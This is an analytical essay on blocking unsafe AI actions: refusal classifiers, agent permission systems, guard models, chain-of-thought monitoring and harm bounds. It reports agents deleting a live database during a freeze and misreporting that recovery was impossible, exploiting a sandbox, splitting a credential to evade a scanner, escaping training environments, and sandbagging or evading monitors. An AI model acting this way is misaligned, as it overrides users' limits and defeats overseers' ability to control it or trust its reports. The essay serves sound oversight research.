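The final system's refusal rate is 0.05 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the 2025 system, but much of that difference doesn't come from the new design. The older design, rebuilt with new thresholds, refused only 0.073 per cent. The fall in compute is much larger. If the rebuilt system used as much compute as the 2025 one, the final system would add about 0.8 per cent to the compute needed to run the model.

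There is weaker evidence that the final system is also safer. Even if it were no safer than the rebuilt older design, testers would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one serious weakness, assuming their attempts were independent.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 refusals in a million queries. If ten of those queries were catastrophic, at least 490 of the refusals would be false alarms. That is about a twentieth as many as a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce, and most users would never see one.

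### Whether people would switch it off

A safety measure that makes a product worse gives its owner a reason to remove it. Users might move to a competitor whose model refuses less, and a company might weaken a check that loses it customers or uses too much computing power. Anthropic's papers offer some support for this. Its researchers rejected a classifier that refused 44 per cent of traffic, and later described refusing an extra 0.38 per cent of traffic and using about 23 per cent more computing power as obstacles to deployment. But they responded by building a check that used less computing power. The papers contain no evidence on whether users leave over refusals or whether companies drop checks for these reasons, so both remain conjecture.

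The drone experiments show how training can change an operator's incentive to turn off the filter. Agents trained without a filter scored higher with it off, so an operator who cared only about the score would turn it off. Agents trained with the filter and a light penalty were almost useless without it. This dependence worries engineers who want to remove a filter, but it would also discourage an operator from disabling it. A language model doesn't depend on an external classifier in this way, because it answers just as well when the classifier is off.

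The opposing argument is that a narrow veto reduces performance less than the alternative. Without one, developers would have to make the whole system cautious, which could reduce performance on many tasks unrelated to the danger. With a separate check, the agent can act boldly wherever the check doesn't block it. Christiano made a similar assumption when he required that acceptable behaviour not make a hard task much harder.

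The published evidence partly supports this. Sharma and colleagues' refusal figures were more than four times as high for the wider list of dangers as for chemical weapons alone. On a sample of the testers' prompts, general safety training reduced successful jailbreaks only from about 16 to 14 per cent, while adding both classifiers reduced them to 0.5 per cent. Oh and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found some forms of safety training make language models worse at reasoning. None of this directly compares a narrow veto with an equally safe, broadly cautious system, so it doesn't settle which loses less usefulness.

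A narrow veto also adds few refusals and relatively little computation, partly because it covers so little. A classifier for chemical weapons does nothing about cyberattacks or fraud, and each further danger needs its own rules and examples. Ten classifiers that each added 0.38 percentage points of refusals could add up to 3.8 points in total. If each also added 23.7 per cent to the computing load, the ten would use more than twice as much computation as the model they protect. Probes would reduce the computation, since several can read the same internal activity, but they would not necessarily reduce the refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific questions than the larger classifiers did.

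## Vetoing the actions of language-model agents

The classifiers that Anthropic built against weapons questions check what a language model writes, but many language models now also act. In a *language-model agent*, software carries out commands that the model writes, such as running a program, editing a file or clicking a button on a web page, and shows the model the result. Each command is a *tool call*, and a blocker for these agents checks it before the software carries it out.

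### From a proposed command to a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this loop for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a project's code. The agent first lists the branches, and a fixed rule allows this immediately because listing can't change anything. The agent then proposes to delete a group of branches from the shared server. No rule allows this, so a classifier reads the user's request and the command. It blocks the call because the deletion is destructive and the request was vague; the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent receives a refusal with the reason, and can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed.

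Saunders and colleagues used much the same loop in their Atari experiments, but blocking is harder with language-model agents. A Pong agent chooses from a handful of moves, whereas a command line accepts any text, including programs that the agent has just written. A safety filter can replace an unsafe acceleration with the nearest safe one, but commands have no obvious equivalent. The system therefore refuses the call and lets the agent choose again, as in Road Runner. This is usually harmless because files stay as they are when no command runs, unlike a cart that keeps rolling towards a ledge when its controller does nothing.

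Nobody has a model of everything a command might affect, so engineers can't compute a safe set. Harm also depends on facts that the command doesn't contain. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send $100 to Bob. The transfer is fine if the money goes to the user's son, but a mistake if it goes to a new employee with the same name.

Most of Claude Code's block rules do not apply when the user has clearly asked for the action. Few commands are catastrophic in the strict sense used by Saunders and colleagues, which is unacceptable under any circumstances. Anthropic later added a category of "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, so users who want to take one must do it themselves or change modes.

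### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) based its report largely on social media posts by Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but nothing blocked the command when the agent ran it.

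The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. A blocker that relied on the agent's own account of what could be undone would have wrongly treated the deletion as irreversible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes involves checking individual commands. Separating the databases keeps the agent from reaching live data, and better restoration tools make some otherwise catastrophic mistakes recoverable.

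### Approval fatigue

The simplest check is to ask the user before every risky command, as Claude Code originally did by default. Users nearly always say yes. Anthropic first reported that they accept 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

Such a high rate could simply mean that most commands are harmless, so it doesn't show whether people catch dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

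Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The human testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the testers would probably have had to be much more careful to match the classifier.

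A classifier trained on the testers' decisions, as in the Atari experiments, would see most of the dangerous commands labelled as acceptable.

Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used its coding agent, Codex, had allowed every command beginning with "python". This rule lets the agent do almost anything without approval, because it can write the action as a Python program.

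### A classifier in place of the human

Auto mode replaces most of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo through version control. When auto mode starts, it also suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary programs. All other actions go to the classifier.

This classifier is a language model with written instructions, so nobody had to collect thousands of examples of catastrophes to train it. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, it rereads the case in the second stage and reasons about it before deciding.

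The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removed the results because they may contain a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. Without this information, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

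Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms | Misses, real actions | Misses, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms in 10,000 calls, but it raises the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. A designer who cared only about catastrophes would stop at the first stage. The 17 per cent is uncertain because it comes from nine misses in 52 actions, which is consistent with a true rate from about 8 to 30 per cent. Anthropic had so few examples because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can label it. The same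 scarcity made the Atari labels hard to collect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has asked for tidier proposed changes but hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording that helped more than it hurt.

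Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Its evidence from real use is weaker than its evidence from the experiment with testers. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the sessions.

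Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 prompt-injection attacks against agents in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result shows little about auto mode's classifier, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the same models succeeded even with permission checks turned off. OpenAI's automatic review got a better test with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review.

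An independent stress test, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave a much less favourable result, a miss rate of 81 per cent on 128 scenarios. The testers deliberately made the user's permission ambiguous, so this is not an estimate of the everyday rate, but it suggests that the weakness Anthropic described is large. Many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which the classifier never sees, so part of the problem is a gap in coverage.

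### A sandbox with a reviewer at its edge

Codex relies more heavily on fixed limits. It runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. By default, it can read files, change files in one folder and run local commands there, but has no network access. Nothing checks individual actions inside the sandbox. The agent must ask permission to do anything outside it, and in Auto-review mode a second language model answers instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what this reviewer should stop, including searching for passwords, sending private data to untrusted places and permanently destroying data.

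Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It caught 99.3 per cent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or steal data, and 90.2 per cent when the test also included deletion and tampering. The researchers thought most of the additional misses were not serious. They don't report a false-alarm rate directly. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests that users had approved, but user approval is a poor standard if people approve most dangerous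 commands.

The sandbox limits are more dependable than either language model because they don't depend on interpreting a command. A program without network access can't send data over the network, whatever its purpose, provided the restriction works. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer offers no such certainty. Testers misled it into approving commands, and it can't stop harm that the agent does inside the sandbox.

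### Rules in a small language

Wang and colleagues designed AgentSpec, a language for writing checks that give the same result every time. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and what to do if they hold. The rule for the transfer to Bob runs whenever the agent is about to send money, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action instead, or make the language model reconsider. Checking took a few milliseconds, compared with about 25 seconds for an average coding task.

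These rules resemble the written rules behind shields, but no one computes which states lead to harm later. A rule can depend only on the proposed action and what has happened so far. It works best when refusing the last step is enough to prevent the harm.

They tested it on three kinds of agent. For the coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote one rule for each category. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts. The researchers' claim of over 90 per cent appears to leave out two categories, with 58 attempts in total, where the agent's code didn't contain the fault that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 91 per cent of the remaining 364. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

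The benchmark mixes serious actions, such as copying sensitive files, with ordinary bugs, such as a badly chosen random seed. All its instructions are risky, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal programming.

Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79 per cent of hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With 12 rules, it carried out none. One rule, which allowed pouring only onto objects that can safely get wet, covered 96 of the 250 hazards. The rules also reduced success on safe tasks from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. For a self-driving system, rules prevented traffic violations in all eight test scenarios.

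Writing rules by hand takes work, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules caught 87 per cent of risky code and handled five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, protecting only the files that appeared in the examples, and others were too broad. For example, a rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

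### Guard models that read the policy

Companies usually write their safety policies in ordinary prose, and few are in a form that a program can check. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to turn policy documents into logical rules and group them by the actions they govern. When an agent proposes an action, a guard model looks up the relevant rules and uses search tools and other models to decide whether each condition in them is true. A program then checks the action against the rules.

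The rules use the same temporal logic as the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, but language models supply both the rules and the facts, so the guard has no comparable guarantee. Some of the extracted rules are also wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight, learned from examples, and allow an action if

P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

where each probability is larger the more weight the satisfied rules have, and ε sets how strict the guard is. Suppose that taking an action breaks one rule and that leaving it out breaks none. If the rule's weight is 2, the two probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88, and the difference is −0.76. If the weight is 0.2, they are 0.45 and 0.55, and the difference is −0.10. With ε at −0.2, the guard blocks the first action and allows the second. A rule about a catastrophe would therefore need a large weight, and the guard would have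 to learn it from examples.

To test the guard, researchers attacked a web-browsing agent until it broke policies on six kinds of site, including an online shop and a code-hosting service. Some attacks planted misleading examples in the agent's memory, and others altered the web pages. Human reviewers checked the labels on the roughly 3,000 resulting records. The guard judged 90 to 92 per cent of cases correctly, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8 per cent. A simpler method, in which GPT-4o checked every rule and blocked on any apparent violation, was right 82 per cent of the time and had false-alarm rates of 15 to 18 per cent.

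The improvement was smaller when the guard worked alongside a live agent. On the code-hosting site, the share of successfully completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 per cent. On the map site, the best of the six, it rose from 67.9 to 80.5 per cent. These figures also depend on how well the agent responded to the guard's feedback. The guard took more than 30 seconds per case in the earlier test, which would be slow for an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

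### Harm spread over many steps

Checking each tool call separately can miss harm that no single call reveals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they reached the edge of the sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post results only to an internal chat channel, but a public benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its results to the repository.

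In another case, a scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an access credential. The model rewrote the command so that the credential never appeared in one piece, and wrote in its notes that it did this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. An agent can find actions that a blocker misses without further training, because it can read the refusal and try something else within the same session.

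OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Shields also track past events, but they store only the facts that a fixed rule needs, while this monitor has to work out what a long series of steps is leading to.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. It reported that they caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that the misses were all low severity, but it gave no rates. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so the outcome may have been low severity, but the command was dangerous. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

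### Vetoes in training and after release

The blockers for Atari agents and robots were meant to make learning safe. Auto mode, Auto-review and the two research systems instead check agents whose training has finished. During training, developers rely mainly on containment. For certain training tasks, OpenAI runs models' actions in sandboxes that limit what code the models can run and whether they can affect the outside world. As in a robot simulator, a disastrous command does no harm unless the sandbox fails.

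Sandboxes have failed in both testing and training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions through a gap in their coverage, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI said that its reward signal already penalised this behaviour, which fits the earlier evidence that penalties don't reliably prevent an action. It paused training of its most capable models, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October.

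The published accounts of these tool-call vetoes don't compare agents trained with and without them, so their effect on training is unknown. The experiments with drones and spacecraft suggest that an agent trained behind a veto might come to depend on it. The Road Runner results suggest that an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might also learn which commands the classifier misses. A released agent's network doesn't change between commands, so a miss isn't immediately reinforced, but new models could learn from the misses if developers trained them on records of those sessions.

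Within a session, the limit on refusals matters more. If the classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous calls and the misses are independent, an agent that keeps proposing such calls has a 43 per cent chance of getting one through in its first three attempts and a 98 per cent chance in twenty.

The only training change OpenAI describes was to the agent, not the blocker. Its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and training it to remember them kept it well behaved for longer. This should reduce the number of dangerous calls that reach the blocker, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much.

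## When the overseer cannot tell whether an action is catastrophic

Every blocker depends at some point on a person who can tell a catastrophe from an acceptable action. That person labels the examples, writes the rule or approves the command. If the person's judgement is wrong, a classifier that copies it accurately or a shield that enforces it reliably will repeat the mistake.

### Four ways judgement fails

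An agent may act too fast or too often for a person to check its actions. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders pointed out that even the safety driver of a self-driving car can find it hard to notice a problem and intervene in time. Classifiers, shields and safety filters handle this problem well because they check actions at machine speed once somebody has supplied the labels, the rule or the model.

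Some actions are too technical for most people to judge. Suppose an agent sends an order to a machine that makes DNA. The order is a long string of letters, and few people could tell whether it encodes a harmless protein or part of a virus. People can't label such orders reliably, so a classifier can't learn from their labels which orders to block. A shield would work only if specialists could write down which sequences are dangerous.

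In other cases each step is harmless and only the sequence does damage. An agent with access to a company's accounts might add a supplier on Monday, raise a payment limit on Wednesday and pay a large invoice on Friday. Each step is routine, but together they may be a theft. A classifier that judges one action at a time can't stop a pattern like this, but a shield can if somebody foresaw it, because the shield's automaton keeps track of earlier steps.

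Finally, the overseer may judge correctly but on false observations. A guard watching a recording of an empty corridor has no reason to raise the alarm. None of the earlier methods solves this. A shield with a perfect model still relies on the state its sensors report, and the margins in safety filters cover only errors of limited size, which deliberately misleading observations can exceed. Saunders thought human intervention could still work when the overseer is part of the agent's environment, but only if the overseer blocks every action that would harm or manipulate them or interfere with their communication channel. The overseer has to block these actions in advance, while the observations are still accurate.

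### Why copying the overseer better does not help

With more labels, a classifier matches human judgment more closely, including where people are consistently wrong. These mistakes cluster around actions with consequences that the agent can foresee and the overseer can't, and a more capable agent will propose more actions of this kind.

Researchers can study this problem by letting a weak model oversee a stronger one. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a test with four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 language model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, in which each size judged all four. For each agent size, the judges had to distinguish 200 deceptive records of the agent's work from 200 honest ones. Ordinary language-model judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Letting a judge reason before answering did not reliably help, because the larger agents'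 fabrications were coherent. A method based on formal verification stayed above 90 per cent accuracy at every agent size. This is encouraging for deceptions that a formal check can express, though the test covered only six known types.

Training against a weak judge can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, among judges from the same family, models in training learned to exploit the weaker ones faster. The paper cautions that its only judge smaller than the model in training solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiment did not cleanly test a weak judge overseeing a strong learner. It also cites a study in which training on school mathematics problems raised the judge's pass rate while the share of correct answers stayed flat.

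### Judging predicted consequences

People who can't follow an action may still be able to judge its outcome. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examined this idea with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates its many locks, motors and other devices. Given the footage from a camera so far and a possible sequence of actions, a predictor predicts the video the camera would record next. People can't follow the actions, but they can watch the predicted video and say whether the diamond is still there. A second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the system searches for the sequence with the best predicted verdict.

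Judging actions by their predicted observations deals with the problem of speed, since a model does the watching. It also deals with technical actions and harmful sequences of actions, as far ahead as the prediction reaches. It fails when the observations are false. Suppose the best honest plan keeps a diamond on its pedestal 99 per cent of the time, because a robber occasionally wins. Another plan fixes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, so the camera shows a diamond 99.99 per cent of the time. A search for the plan most likely to show a diamond will choose the photograph, even if it is the only such plan among millions. The method fails here even though the predictor made no mistake and the people judged the video correctly.

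More cameras would make the overseer harder to fool. Christiano and colleagues recommend adding them but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Their alternative starts from the predictor, which could hardly forecast the picture after the tampering unless its calculations somehow represented the tampering. They therefore want to train an extra part of the network, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, for example when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

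At least two reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* turns what the predictor represents into an answer. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They give the same answers on every training case that people label correctly, but different answers when the tampering is too clever for a person to spot. If people mislabel 1 per cent of the training cases, the human simulator scores 100 per cent and the direct translator 99 per cent, so these mistakes make training favour the wrong reporter.

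Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to favour the direct translator and found a counterexample to each. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, and claimed only that they couldn't rule out ordinary training producing the human simulator. By contrast, a blocker trained on human vetoes is designed to be a human simulator.

### Two replies

One reply is Saunders's argument that an overseer has an easier job than the agent. The SmartVault example partly supports this. Whether the diamond is on its pedestal is a plain fact, so an evaluator who was truthfully told it was not there could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

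An overseer has to veto a catastrophic action before it does damage. Few people would recognise the DNA order that starts an epidemic, though everybody would recognise the epidemic itself. Recognising a dangerous action is easier when it resembles its result, as with a car accelerating towards a pedestrian, than when a long or technical chain of causes lies between them.

The other approach is to confine the agent to actions that people can judge. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies this to an AI system that can only answer questions. Even if only its answers can leave its box, they affect the world, and the system might use them to persuade its controllers to release it. The paper therefore proposes a *low-bandwidth Oracle*, which chooses from a short list of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. The list removes most of the difficulty of judging technical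 actions, but a series of individually safe answers could still cause harm.

Confining the agent to the list sacrifices whatever it could have achieved outside it. Christiano and colleagues considered avoiding plans that people can't understand, but they worry that such plans may be very effective and that someone will then deploy a system that uses them.

### What the proposed remedies could fix

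Researchers have proposed several ways to extend what an overseer can judge. The table shows where each should help if it works as intended.

| Remedy | Too fast or too many | Too technical | Harmful only as a sequence | False observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicted consequences | Yes, if a model does the judging | Yes | Yes, as far as the prediction reaches | No |
| Assistants or debate | No, it adds time | Partly | If a participant points out the pattern | If a participant knows and reveals it |
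| Read the agent's reasoning | Yes, with an automated monitor | If the text gives the purpose | If the text gives the plan | If the text mentions the tampering |
| Block the unfamiliar | If the action can wait | Yes, with many false alarms | No, if each step is familiar | No, if the false picture looks normal |
| Cautious estimate of harm | If the calculation is fast enough | If some theory covers the danger | If "harm" covers later results | In principle |
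| Proof against a world model | Yes, if checking a proof is quick | If specialists can write the rule | Yes | If the model includes the sensors and ways to fool them |

### Assistants and debates

*Assisted evaluation* gives the overseer help from other AI systems. In the recursive version that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) summarises, AI assistants help people grade a system's work, and those people then train the next assistants. Splitting a hard question into smaller ones can make each one easy enough for a person to answer. Splitting works less well when the harm comes only from a sequence of actions as a whole, because someone still has to combine the answers.

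In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. For the DNA order, a judge who doesn't know virology would only need to follow an exchange in which one side points to a dangerous stretch and the other argues that it is harmless. A debater could also expose a tampered camera if it knew about the tampering and gained by revealing it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems. It also summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games. For a given skill gap between overseer and system, debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger.

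*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment in which human and weaker AI judges faced the same debater. The people improved their judgments, but the AI judges did not. If that holds generally, debate would be hard to use in blockers, because the judges it helps are too slow to check every action. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is too early to rank debate against other forms of assisted oversight for agents in real use. The evidence for one alternative, rewarding individual steps of reasoning, comes mainly from mathematics and coding, where people can check a step, which is often not possible in open-ended work.

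### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text may reveal an action's purpose. A monitor that couldn't interpret a command might still read that the agent means to hide something from the user, so monitoring the chain of thought could help with all four failures.

An agent's chain of thought helps the overseer only if it is readable, reflects the reasoning that produced the action, and, as *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds, lets a monitor detect the danger. The last condition is hard to meet on technical matters. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines whether monitors can recognize a flawed written argument when its conclusion looks acceptable. A monitor that checks only conclusions will accept every such argument.

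In September 2026, OpenAI announced a decline in how well monitors can read its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's documentation calls it "a substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

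These results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a blocker's guarantee is supposed to hold even for an agent looking for a way past it, so adversarial tests are the relevant ones. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

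The causes may go beyond one model. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as one cause. It also lists others that researchers have proposed, including training a model against its monitor and accidentally letting graders see its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass their internal results through the same layers repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps at all.

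*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable link between capability and monitorability in small models. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the link was negative for mathematics and positive for coding. Greater capability therefore does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, where some researchers had hoped monitoring would be reliable. The study used only harmless behaviour as a stand-in for dangerous behaviour.

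Golchin and Wetter (2026) note in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* that monitors usually read a session after it has finished, when the harm may already have happened. They tested whether models would report their own misbehaviour as it occurred. When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16 per cent of the cases that called for it, and none of the most severe misbehaviour.

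### Blocking whatever is unfamiliar

A blocker can also stop any action unlike those the overseer has already judged and hold it for a person to review. The blocker only has to measure how unusual an action is, so it can catch a strange DNA order without anyone having to understand it. The reviewer still doesn't know enough virology to judge the order, though, and must either refuse it or consult an expert. A capable agent doing new work would produce many such orders.

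The payments from the company's accounts would pass the check because each step is familiar, and so would a tampered camera feed that shows an ordinary day. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines conformal prediction with earlier methods for making agents act conservatively, so that the guarantee applies to a series of actions instead of a single one.

### A cautious estimate of harm

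*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the overseer's verdict on each action with an estimate of how dangerous the action could be, given everything observed so far. The system uses many theories of how the world works. Each theory i starts with a prior probability P(i), and the system raises the probability of theories that predict the observations well. Each theory also gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm.

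They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Taking the average opinion is risky because the correct member may be in the minority. Taking the most alarming opinion is safe, but gives a veto to every far-fetched theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories from most to least probable and keep those that are probable enough. A theory stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Then

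P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over the theories kept of P(harm | theory)

holds at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α < δ × P(true theory), where P(true theory) is the prior.

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1, 1 and 60 per cent under each, respectively. The weighted average is about 1.4 per cent, so a guard that uses the average and blocks anything above 5 per cent would allow the action. With α at 0.01, the system keeps all three theories, the highest estimate is 60 per cent, and the guard blocks the action. With α at 0.05, the third theory drops out because 2 per cent is less than 5 per cent of the total. The highest estimate falls to 1 per cent and the guard allows the action.

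The proof relies on the fact that observations produced by the true theory seldom lower its probability much. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If that never happens, its probability stays above α, and a theory above α is always kept because the theories' probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The highest estimate among the theories kept is then at least as high as the true theory's estimate.

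The condition on α is demanding. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below one in 20 million. A theory with a probability of one in 20 million could stop an action by itself. The true theory must also be on the list, and the system must calculate all the probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound that needs only one cautious theory, but it assumes independent observations, which a learning agent doesn't produce. It also holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

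They tested the bounds on a small gambling problem. The agent chose among ten options with unknown average payouts for up to 25 steps, and the game exploded if a single payout exceeded a limit, so the most profitable options were also the most dangerous. With a very small α, the guard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guard rejected few actions and the agent often died. At that setting, the guard usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of causing an explosion was 50 per cent.

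Many agents died even under a guard that had access to the true theory, when it allowed a 10 per cent risk at each step. If every action carried that risk, 93 per cent of full-length games would end in an explosion. A δ-shield has the same weakness, because it also limits the risk of each action rather than the total risk over a run.

Suppose an agent can tamper with the sensors, and one theory defines harm as what actually occurs while another defines it as what the sensors record. The theories make the same predictions while the sensors work, so no amount of data from that period can separate them, just as no amount of training data separates the direct translator from the human simulator. With a small enough α, the cautious method keeps both theories, so the guard can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory. This protection matters most before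 an attempt succeeds, because the false records would then count as evidence against the true theory.

Bengio and colleagues list the remaining problems. Nobody knows how to limit the guard's overcaution or calculate these probabilities efficiently for a realistic world. A neural network would have to approximate them, and the agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation, as the Road Runner agent did with its classifier.

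### Proofs about a model of the world

The harm estimate could be part of a larger plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a *world model* that predicts the effects of their outputs, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. Shields have the same three parts. For the water tank, the world model was the range of possible flows, the specification was the rule about levels and the valve, and solving the game provided the proof.

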